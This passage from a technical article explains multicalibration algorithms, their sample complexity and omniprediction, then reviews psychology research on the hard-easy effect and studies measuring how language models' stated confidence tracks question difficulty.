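If every correction can break another group, the algorithm might seem liable to go around in circles. It can't, because every shift lowers the Brier score. Take a cell with confidence $v$ and accuracy $a$. For an answer with outcome $y$, changing the confidence from $v$ to $a$ lowers the squared error by

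$$(v-y)^2 - (a-y)^2 = (v-a)(v+a-2y).$$

The average of $y$ in the cell is $a$, so the average reduction is $(v-a)^2$, the squared gap. Answers outside the cell keep their confidence, so the Brier score over all the data falls by $\mu(g,v)\,\Delta(g,v)^2$. The procedure for reconciling two forecasters relies on the same fact. If a cell holds 10% of the data and has a gap of 15 points, the drop is $0.10 \times 0.15^2 = 0.00225$. The score cannot fall below zero, so a model that starts at 0.160 could go through at most 71 shifts that each lower it by that amount.

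The general bound comes from the smallest improvement that a round can make. Suppose some group still fails the condition, so that its cells add up to more than $\alpha$. Rounding leaves at most $1/\alpha + 1$ confidence levels, so the largest cell contributes at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1/\alpha + 1} = \frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha} \ge \frac{\alpha^2}{2}.$$

Rounding the new confidence moves it by at most $\alpha/2$, which cancels at most $\alpha^2/4$ of the improvement. Each round therefore lowers the Brier score by at least $\alpha^2/4$. Since the score starts no higher than 1, the algorithm stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. For $\alpha = 0.001$ the bound is 4 million rounds, although the example above needed three.

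Without rounding, each shift could create a new confidence level, and the cells would become smaller and smaller. Roth notes that the algorithm would still finish but might need many more rounds.

The proof also shows that multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. The initial rounding can raise the Brier score by slightly more than $\alpha$, and every later step lowers it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose squared error is less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best one in the set.

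### One score for many decisions

People who use the same confidence score often want different things from it. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals any error, and a reader loses three minutes to each error they miss. If they trust an answer with confidence $p$, they lose $3(1-p)$ minutes on average, so they should check every answer below 67%. A reader who loses five minutes to each missed error should check every answer below 80%.

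In the example, the original model gives every answer 70% confidence, so the first reader checks nothing and loses 1,125 minutes to the 375 errors. Under the crude rule "check all the mathematics", the reader would have lost 950 minutes. After the three shifts, the reader checks only advanced mathematics and loses 930 minutes. The second reader uses the same shifted scores, checks everything, and loses 1,000 minutes, compared with 1,250 under the crude rule.

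A loss function is a formula, like these two, for what each action costs given the outcome. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves people with many different loss functions. Each person chooses the best action for the stated probability under their own loss function, and does about as well as the best rule in some comparison class. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proves that a multicalibrated predictor has this property for every loss function that is convex and changes at a bounded rate, even if the loss function was unknown during training. The groups have to reflect the comparison class. To do about as well as the rule "check all the mathematics", for instance, the predictor must be multicalibrated on mathematics.

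Consider all the inputs with the same confidence $v$. Multicalibration means that, among these inputs, a comparison rule's recommendations are almost uncorrelated with the outcomes. For example, if the rule recommends checking 40% of the right answers, it also recommends checking about 40% of the wrong ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing the rule's varied recommendations with their average therefore hardly raises the expected loss. The averaged rule recommends the same action for all these inputs, so a user who picks the best action for probability $v$ does at least as well.

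*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives a numerical version for forecasts made one after another, in which the extra loss is at most twice the multicalibration error. Omniprediction does not require full multicalibration. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a later theorem needs only overall calibration and multiaccuracy, and it covers non-convex loss functions. *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes this work as heavily theoretical, with far fewer experiments than other research on predictive uncertainty.

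### Calibration on a new mix of questions

The constant-confidence model from the first section was calibrated on the even mix of capitals and citations but not at the library, where 90% of the questions were about citations. A model calibrated within both groups gives 95% confidence on capitals and 65% on citations, and both figures stay right whatever the mix.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, define multicalibration in a way that makes this connection general: a model is multicalibrated if it stays calibrated after reweighting the data by each group. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common an input is in the new population than in the old one. If the chance that an answer is right depends only on the input, then for every confidence level $v$

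$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[(f(x)-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}$ is 1 for inputs with confidence $v$ and 0 for the rest. At the library, $w$ is 0.2 for capitals and 1.8 for citations. Whenever $w$ is a weighted sum of groups in $G$, as it is here, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of errors that multicalibration keeps small. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, credit a 2022 paper by Kim and colleagues with linking multicalibration to domain adaptation, the problem of carrying a model over to a new population.

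Small errors can grow when the population changes. If a group makes up 1% of the old data and 50% of the new, its weight is 50, and its contribution to the calibration error can increase by a factor of 50. The guarantee also fails if the new population differs in a way that the groups do not capture. If the library's users ask about more obscure theorems than the test included, and no group separates obscure theorems from famous ones, 65% may be far too high for them. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of questions that never appeared in the old data, since no weight can make up for missing answers.

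### How many marked answers it takes

The algorithm repeatedly reuses the same marked answers, which makes overfitting likely. Each shift changes which answers share a confidence level, so the cells it examines next depend on chance features of the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit overfitting with a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for hiding any one record's influence on a result. Their algorithm receives a noisy estimate of a cell's accuracy only when the current confidence is clearly wrong, and otherwise receives only a signal that the cell is close enough. Detommaso and colleagues instead use larger cells, each containing all answers at or below a given confidence, or all answers at or above it. When accuracy varies continuously with confidence, this leaves the definition of perfect multicalibration unchanged.

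The amount of data that multicalibration requires was unknown until 2026. Researchers usually measure the error by computing $\sum_v \mu(g,v)\,|\Delta(g,v)|$ for each group $g$, which is the group's ECE multiplied by its share of the data, and taking the largest value. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ marked answers are enough to reduce this error to $\varepsilon$ and, in the worst case, necessary, ignoring logarithmic factors. Converted to the same measure, the original algorithm needed about $\varepsilon^{-7}$, and some later ones needed more.

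Overall calibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ answers, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy is enough. The same rate holds if the list of groups stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, ten overlapping groups divide the inputs into at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ separate sets, and the analyst can estimate the accuracy on each one. The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ appears when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the proof's hard case, accuracy rises in about $1/\varepsilon$ small steps, and the groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated model must get almost every step right. Estimating one step to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ answers, which gives $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in total.

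The method that first achieved this rate produces a randomized predictor, which can give two identical people different scores. Drawing one score for each input in advance and keeping it can make the predictor miscalibrated. Noarov and Roth describe two equally common inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. For the first, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3. For the second, these probabilities are swapped. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the outcomes are 1 when it outputs 1/3, and two-thirds are 1 when it outputs 2/3. But if each input keeps only one of these scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

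Noarov and Roth solve the problem by estimating an interval for the accuracy on each input that recurs in the data and allowing only scores near that interval. The more often an input appears, the narrower its interval and the less room there is for randomness. Their predictor gives each input a fixed score and needs about

$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log |G|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

marked answers, where $|G|$ is the number of groups. Extra groups are cheap, because only their logarithm counts. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the formula gives about 10,800 answers with a thousand groups and 13,500 with a million.

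Goals weaker than multicalibration need less data. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, studied the combination of overall calibration and multiaccuracy, which is enough for omniprediction. Randomization does help in this case. Omniprediction alone needs even less data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) argues that calibrated multiaccuracy necessarily takes more, and Noarov and Roth reach omniprediction directly at a rate of about $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

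| Goal | Growth in marked answers | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration, or omniprediction directly | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized scores | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 2,900 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |

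These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, including the number of groups, so they show how the requirements grow but can't be used to plan sample sizes. They are also worst cases. Omniprediction is enough for someone who only needs good decisions, but a reader who wants 80% confidence to mean 80% accuracy on mathematics questions needs multicalibration.

### Searching through too many groups to list

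Each round of the algorithm checks every group. This is easy for the 57 subjects of MMLU, but combinations of four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes make about 63 million groups. Instead, a second model can be trained to predict the first model's errors. If any group has a sizable gap, its members' errors are partly predictable, and the second model can supply the next shift.

This turns the search for the worst group into a problem called weak agnostic learning, which is to find a rule that predicts the labels better than chance whenever some rule in a collection does somewhat better than chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration and weak agnostic learning are about equally hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow as some power of the number of groups.

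Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, calculated how much data this indirect search needs. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the collection of groups, a measure of the complexity of the patterns it can pick out. Okoroafor's algorithm accesses the groups only through a learning procedure and needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ marked answers, whereas earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least $\varepsilon^{-7}$. A method with unlimited computing time needs about $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$. For $d$ between roughly $1/\varepsilon$ and a fixed power of it, Okoroafor proves that no method restricted to a reasonable number of calls to the learning procedure can match that.

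Checking somebody else's model can be harder than building a multicalibrated one. Okoroafor shows that, for some collections of groups, even approximating a given model's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard because a group's calibration gaps may be positive at some confidence levels and negative at others. One call to the learning procedure can find the worst group for a given pattern of signs, but with $m$ confidence levels there are $2^m$ patterns. An auditor with a short list of named groups can instead compute each group's error directly.

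### When ordinary training is enough

All of this assumes that someone corrects the model after training. Błasiok and colleagues asked whether a model that only minimizes squared error, the Brier score of its predictions, might be multicalibrated without that correction. A model that can represent the true probabilities exactly will be multicalibrated, but some simple models will not. Logistic regression, for instance, can minimize its expected loss without even being calibrated overall, because it may be unable to represent the necessary correction.

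Neural networks are more flexible because the correction can be built into a larger network. If a network with $n$ nodes is not multicalibrated with respect to the groups that $k$-node networks can recognize, then some $k$-node network detects the error. Adding a suitable multiple of its output to the original network's output gives a network with $n + k + 2$ nodes and a noticeably lower loss.

But the lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks get larger. As the size increases in steps of $k + 2$ nodes, fewer than $1/\alpha$ steps can lower the loss by more than $\alpha$. Across all starting sizes, at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$ are "unlucky", meaning that the next step would lower the loss by more than $\alpha$. At every other size, a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is multicalibrated with an error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$,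 where the error is the size of a group's gap times its share of the data. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to other standard training losses, including cross-entropy. They also show that adding a small penalty for network size to the loss avoids the unlucky sizes.

The guarantee is weak for groups of realistic size. Suppose we want a gap of at most 5 points in every group that makes up 10% of the inputs and that a 100-node network can recognize. The permitted error is $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.000025, even with perfect minimization. The theorem then allows up to 4 million unlucky sizes, so it guarantees nothing for any particular network smaller than that. A sharper analysis might lower the count, but Błasiok and colleagues show that a bound of this form is essentially the best possible for a simpler family of functions, which depend on only a few of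 their inputs.

The theorem also concerns the best network of a given size on the whole population, and does not establish whether training on a finite sample finds that network. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". It applies to a network trained to predict the outcome in question, but pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token. Confidence here means the probability that a whole answer is right.

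## Experiments on people: the hard-easy effect and its statistical critics

Psychologists studied how the difficulty of questions affects people's calibration decades before the tests on neural networks. In their experiments, people are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect comes from people's judgment and how much from the way researchers sort questions into hard and easy.

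### Confidence moves less than accuracy

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the effect in a 1977 paper. They gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In this kind of test, a person might say whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then state the probability that this choice is right. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one.

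In one experiment described in *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), 50 psychology graduate students took a long test. The researchers ranked the students by how many questions they got right, and the questions by how many students got them right. The best-informed students were clearly underconfident on the easiest questions, and the worst-informed were clearly overconfident on the hardest. Across 16 experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people noticed how hard a test was but did not adjust their confidence enough.

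Expertise in a subject made no difference to calibration once accuracy was equal. When psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things, they got 76% right on both sets and were about equally well calibrated on both.

Confidence matches accuracy at some level of difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put this crossover in the 1977 data at about 75% correct, while Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, put it at about 80%.

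In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff counted a question as easy if most participants got it right, then used the same answers to measure calibration. Lucky guesses push a question into the easy group and also make people look underconfident there. They acknowledged in 1980 that this exaggerates the hard-easy effect. In one check, they took 50 hard and 50 easy questions that other people had already answered, gave the two sets as separate tests to new groups of 48 and 45 people, and got almost the same calibration curves as before.

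For the 1980 study they ranked 500 questions without looking at any answers. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and they assumed that the closer the numbers were, the harder the question would be. People got 58% of the harder half right and 81% of the easier half. To measure how well confidence kept up, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff computed a sensitivity ratio,

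$$s = \frac{f_{\text{easy}} - f_{\text{hard}}}{d_{\text{easy}} - d_{\text{hard}}},$$

where $f$ is mean confidence and $d$ is accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that confidence changes as much as accuracy does. The average was 0.37 for 12 untrained people and 0.30 for 15 people who had practiced with feedback on their calibration. It was 0.60 for eight people who knew the research on calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. These experts had apparently tried so hard not to be overconfident that they ended up underconfident by 7 points overall.

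The crossover also differed between the groups. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the untrained people would have been neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 78% right, and the experts on one where they got 58% right. One group can therefore look better calibrated than another merely because its score on the test is closer to its own crossover.

### Explanations from psychology

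Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the effect to insensitivity to difficulty. They doubted that people could easily do better, because a question seems hard to you just when it leaves you unsure. To correct for difficulty, you would have to feel fairly sure of an answer, notice that the question looks hard, and then lower your confidence.

Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) defended a more detailed version based on signal detection theory. In their model, people use a set of cutoffs to turn a feeling of certainty into a number, so a feeling above one cutoff becomes "90%" and a feeling above a higher one becomes "100%". When questions get harder, people don't move their cutoffs enough, so the same feeling still becomes "90%" even though answers that produce it are now right less often. Critics reply that the model only restates the effect in different words.

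Others attributed the effect to a bias in how people handle evidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992) argued that people respond to the strength of evidence and neglect its weight, as when an employer is impressed by a glowing reference from someone who barely knows the candidate. Another proposal was that people search their memory for reasons that support the answer they have chosen. Juslin and colleagues object that this can't explain underconfidence on easy questions, unless people switch to searching for opposing reasons once accuracy passes about 75%.

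Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, instead emphasized random error. They started from a contradiction between two lines of research, one finding people underconfident and the other overconfident. Suppose people's private judgments are perfectly calibrated, but the numbers they report are randomly a little too high or too low. They then report 100% for some answers that deserve 90%, so fewer than 100% of the answers reported as certain are right, which looks like overconfidence. But among the answers that deserve 100%, they report 90% for some, which looks like underconfidence. The same data can show either error, depending on whether the researcher groups answers by the confidence people reported or by the confidence the answers deserved.

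Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute overconfidence to the choice of questions. They propose that people first try to answer from memory and simple logic. If someone can't recall whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants, they fall back on clues that usually work, for example that Bonn was once West Germany's capital and capitals tend to be large. Their confidence reflects how often such a clue is right. But quiz writers like surprising facts. Asked whether New York or Rome lies farther north, many people would wrongly choose New York because its winters are colder. A test full of such questions lowers accuracy without lowering confidence.

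If this explanation is right, overconfidence should disappear when researchers draw questions at random from a defined set, such as all German cities above a certain size. Early experiments supported this prediction. Griffin and Tversky replied that the random questions were easier, since people got 72% right on the German cities and 53% on ordinary trivia. They and several other groups, including Suantak and colleagues, then tested hard sets of questions and found overconfidence again.

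Juslin and colleagues collected 95 sets of results with ordinary quiz questions and 35 with randomly drawn ones. Mean confidence was 73% in both collections, while accuracy was 64% on the quiz questions and 72% on the random ones. The signed gaps were therefore +9 and +1 points. To address the objection about difficulty, they then compared hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%. The gap was +10 points for quiz questions and +5 for random ones. The choice of questions therefore explains part of the overconfidence, but about half of it remained on hard, randomly drawn questions.

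### Three ways to get the effect without any bias

Juslin and colleagues argued that most of the remaining effect was a product of the analysis. Part of it arises because the confidence scale has ends. Someone who is certain can only err by reporting less than 100%, and someone who is guessing can only err by reporting more than 50%. Random reporting errors therefore lower confidence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones. A person who wrote down random numbers between 50% and 100% would average 75% on every test, and so would look overconfident when accuracy was below 75% and underconfident when it was above. From their own laboratory's data, Juslin and colleagues estimated that typical reporting errors alone would put confidence 6 points above accuracy when accuracy is 50%, and 6 points below it when accuracy is 100%.

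Linear dependency arises because researchers plot the signed gap against accuracy, which is already part of the gap. If luck raises accuracy on a test by 5 points, the test moves toward the "easy" side of the plot and its gap falls by 5 points. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented units, which could be people or topics, each with true confidence and true accuracy of 75%.

| Unit | True accuracy | Luck (points) | Observed accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) |
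|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | +5 | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| 2 | 75% | −5 | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| 3 | 75% | +5 | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| 4 | 75% | −5 | 70% | 75% | +5 |

Every unit is equally difficult and none is miscalibrated, yet the correlation between observed accuracy and the gap is −1, and the crossover is at exactly 75%.

The remaining cause is regression, which occurs whenever confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. If a researcher selects the topics with the lowest accuracy, confidence on those topics will be closer to its average than accuracy is to its own. Some of this comes from measurement error and would vanish with more data, but some would remain because there may be topics on which the usual clues fail and people can't tell. Juslin and colleagues accept that the effect is more genuine in such cases, but doubt that a bias in thinking causes it.

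### Merkle's condition

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let $f$ be mean confidence on a test and $d$ the accuracy, so that overconfidence is $f - d$. Over a series of tests, there is a hard-easy effect if overconfidence tends to fall as accuracy rises, which means that their covariance is negative. Expanding the covariance gives

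$$\operatorname{cov}(d, f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(d,f) - \operatorname{var}(d) = \operatorname{sd}(d)\,\big[\operatorname{sd}(f)\operatorname{corr}(d,f) - \operatorname{sd}(d)\big].$$

If accuracy varies at all, $\operatorname{sd}(d)$ is positive, and the sign depends on the bracket. The effect therefore appears exactly when

$$\operatorname{sd}(f)\operatorname{corr}(d,f) < \operatorname{sd}(d).$$

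Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Someone who ignores the questions and picks numbers at random has a correlation of zero and always shows the effect. Merkle gives the example of an undergraduate who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

A perfectly calibrated judge shows it too. For such a judge, accuracy on a test is $d = f + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck, which averages zero whatever the judge's confidence. Overconfidence is $f - d = -\varepsilon$, so

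$$\operatorname{cov}(d, f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(f + \varepsilon, -\varepsilon) = -\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon).$$

The covariance is minus the sampling variance of accuracy. For a test of $K$ questions, where $t$ is the chance of a right answer on each, that variance is the average of $t(1-t)$ divided by $K$. If the chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average of $t(1-t)$ is 1/6. The standard deviation of accuracy due to luck is then 5.8 points on a test of 50 questions and 2.9 points on a test of 200, so the artefact shrinks as tests get longer.

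Most researchers look at the slope of the plot, which may not shrink as tests get longer. The slope equals the covariance divided by the variance of observed accuracy. If all the tests are equally hard, observed accuracy varies only by chance, and longer tests reduce the covariance and the variance in the same proportion, so the slope stays the same. The table gives the slope for a perfectly calibrated judge, assuming the same even spread of chances over all questions.

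| Questions per test | Standard deviation of luck (points) | Slope if all tests are equally hard | Slope if true difficulty varies by 10 points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1 | −0.89 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 5.8 | −0.89 | −0.25 |
| 200 | 2.9 | −0.89 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | −0.89 | −0.02 |

A perfect judge on a series of equally hard tests would show a slope of −0.89, which means that overconfidence falls by 8.9 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. That is steeper than the slopes for real people in the review by Juslin and colleagues, which were −0.72 for quiz questions and −0.53 for randomly chosen ones.

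Merkle then added random reporting errors to the perfect judge. In this model the effect appears as long as the variance of the errors is smaller than the average of $t(1-t)$. Estimates of the error variance from real experiments range from 0.015 to 0.03, while the average of $t(1-t)$ was 0.089 or more in every distribution of questions that Merkle worked through in detail. That average drops to 0.03 only on tests where people are nearly certain about every question. Merkle concludes that the effect can't help anyone choose between theories of confidence, since perfect and terrible judges both show it. That is right about the presence of the effect, but the condition on the variance concerns only the effect's sign. A steep slope would still be informative on long tests whose difficulty really varies, because a perfect judge's slope is close to zero there.

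### What remains after correction

Juslin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the hard-easy effect remained after removing two of the artefacts. They used 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, all with randomly drawn questions. To correct for the scale ends, they subtracted the effect that their model of reporting errors predicted. To correct for linear dependency, they followed a method that Klayman and colleagues published in 1999. They split each set of questions in two, measured difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, then swapped the halves.

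| Correction | Slope, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 ± 0.31 |
| Scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 |
| Both | −0.20 ± 0.27 |

After both corrections, the slope falls from −0.63 to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant. The predicted gap is only +3 points at 50% accuracy and −6 points at 100%. Juslin and colleagues call the remaining effect modest and warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The interval around the final slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one three-quarters as large as the original. The corrected data also contain no ordinary quiz questions, where the uncorrected effect was largest.

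The 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff is harder for the critics to explain. Linear dependency can't have produced its result, because the ranking of the questions didn't depend on anyone's answers. Yet a sensitivity of 0.37 corresponds to a slope of $0.37 - 1 = -0.63$, much steeper than the −0.22 that Juslin and colleagues attribute to the scale ends.

### Can a rational person show the effect?

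The hard-easy effect can be real without being irrational. Suppose someone uses a single clue to judge which of two cities is larger, and the clue is right 90% of the time when one city is much larger and 60% of the time when they are similar in size. If both kinds of question are equally common, the clue is right 75% of the time, and that is the best confidence to give for someone who can't tell the two kinds apart. A person who always gives 75% is calibrated overall, but 15 points overconfident on the hard half and 15 points underconfident on the easy half. This example has the same structure as the one about capitals and citations, except that nobody can tell from the question which group it belongs to.

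In 2008, Moore and Healy applied similar reasoning to people's estimates of their own scores. They separated overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (thinking you did better than others) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate). Overestimation and overplacement usually go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. If inflated self-regard caused the hard-easy effect, overestimation and overplacement should go together.

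Moore and Healy's theory is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. Suppose people expect to get seven questions right on a ten-question quiz, but everyone gets four. You sense that it went badly, so you guess five for yourself. You know less about the others, so you guess six for them. You have overestimated your score and also placed yourself below average. If everyone gets ten, the same reasoning might lead you to guess nine for yourself and eight for the others.

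Overprecision is more persistent. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1976, when people gave a range that should contain an unknown quantity 98% of the time, the true value fell outside it in 20% to 50% of cases. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in this format to random error as well, but also find a modest bias toward staying too close to one's first guess.

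Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, questions whether miscalibration shows that people are irrational. Experiments compare people's confidence with the share of their answers that are right, but they don't measure how confident it would have been rational to be. The comparison reveals irrationality only if a rational person would have been calibrated on that test. Dorst argues that this assumption often fails once the researcher knows the overall score. If a person gets only 50% of a test right, the test probably contained many questions on which reasonable evidence pointed the wrong way. Even if 80% confidence was rational for certain answers, the researcher should then expect fewer than 80% of them to be right, perhaps 70%. Finding that 70% are right would therefore support the view that the person was rational.

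Dorst acknowledges an exception to this argument. If poor reasoning would itself have made a low score much more likely, the score is evidence of overconfidence and can outweigh the other consideration. Dorst proposes predicting how miscalibrated a rational person would be on a particular test and comparing real people with that prediction. This requires a model of the evidence people have when they answer, which is hard to specify for general knowledge.

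The cause of a gap between confidence and accuracy matters less to someone who has to rely on the stated confidence. An answer given with 75% confidence that has a 60% chance of being right is a poor guide whether the person reasoned badly or had misleading evidence. But the gap has to be real, and not a result of sorting questions into hard and easy by scores that partly reflect luck.

### Fixing difficulty before scoring the answers

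A sound study must therefore determine difficulty independently of the answers it scores. Splitting the questions at random does this. Let $d_1$ be accuracy on the half that defines difficulty, and let $f_2 - d_2$ be overconfidence on the other half. For a perfectly calibrated judge,

$$\operatorname{cov}(d_1, f_2 - d_2) = -\operatorname{cov}(f_1 + \varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2) = 0,$$

because luck on one half has nothing to do with confidence or luck on the other. In the four-unit example, the units that scored 80% on the first half would score 75% on average on the second, and the effect would vanish. A judge who gives 75% confidence to everything would still show it, provided that some tests really are harder than others.

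Splitting also makes a real effect look smaller, because luck still affects the measured difficulty. If true difficulty varies by 10 points and is measured with 50 questions, only 74% of the variance in observed accuracy reflects real difficulty, and the slope shrinks by about a quarter. With 200 questions, it shrinks by about 8%. The split-half slope of −0.42 therefore probably understates the effect in the data of Juslin and colleagues. Dividing the slope by the share of the variance that reflects real difficulty corrects for this.

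Researchers can also define difficulty by other people's answers or by a property of the question, such as the ratio between two populations. Neither method removes the distortion at the ends of the scale, which needs its own correction. The rule also applies to language models, since a model misses some questions because they are hard and others by chance.

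## Experiments on language models with difficulty varied

Few experiments on language models determine difficulty independently of the answers they score, so many of them can exaggerate the hard-easy effect in the same way as the early studies of people.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and six ordinary chat models, all released in 2024 or 2025. They registered their main analyses in advance. Their headline figures are a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but their results for the separate question sets, weighted by the number of questions, average about 81% and 72%, though the gap is 9 points in both cases.

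The table gives averages over the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
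| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others, as people usually are. But the sets also differ in subject, format and number of answer options, and the researchers used the models' scores to identify the hard ones. On HaluEval, the models rated answers supplied to them, about half of them deliberately false, so "accuracy" is the share of true answers and doesn't measure difficulty in the usual sense. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 96% in these answers, so its average confidence in the false ones was at least 91%.

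The logic puzzles were easy for four models, which solved 95% to 97% of them, and hard for the other seven, which solved 29% to 45%. Those seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Of the four, three had confidence within 5 points of their accuracy, and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison rests on only 86 puzzles because the researchers dropped 144 others for which at least one model gave no usable answer.

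### Guessing an age at death

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. It works as follows.

1. The prompt gives an American's sex, an age that the person has already reached, and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within the radius.
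3. The researchers calculate the real probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age.
4. They also calculate the highest probability that any guess could have achieved. Difficulty is one minus this maximum.

For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \big(1 - q_j(s)\big),$$

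where $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. If a model is asked about a man who has reached 25, with a radius of 5 years, and guesses 78, the sum adds up his chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83.

The guesses were nearly as good as possible. The best guesses would have averaged a 56.8% chance of success, while those of the reasoning models averaged 54.2% and those of the chat models 52.8%. The models' confidence was much less accurate. With a radius of one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

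Michael and colleagues summarize this with the slope of a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. If a model gives the same confidence to every question, each extra point of difficulty lowers its chance of success by about a point, so its overconfidence grows by about a point and the slope is about 1. If confidence follows difficulty exactly, the slope is 0. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. When the best achievable probability rises by 10 points, confidence rises on average by about 8 points in reasoning models and about 3 in chat models.

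In the 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the corresponding figures were about 4 points for untrained people and 6 for people who knew the research on calibration. The chat models responded to difficulty less than the untrained people did, and the reasoning models responded more than the people who knew the research, although the people were answering a different kind of question.

### Noise, scale ends and memorized tables

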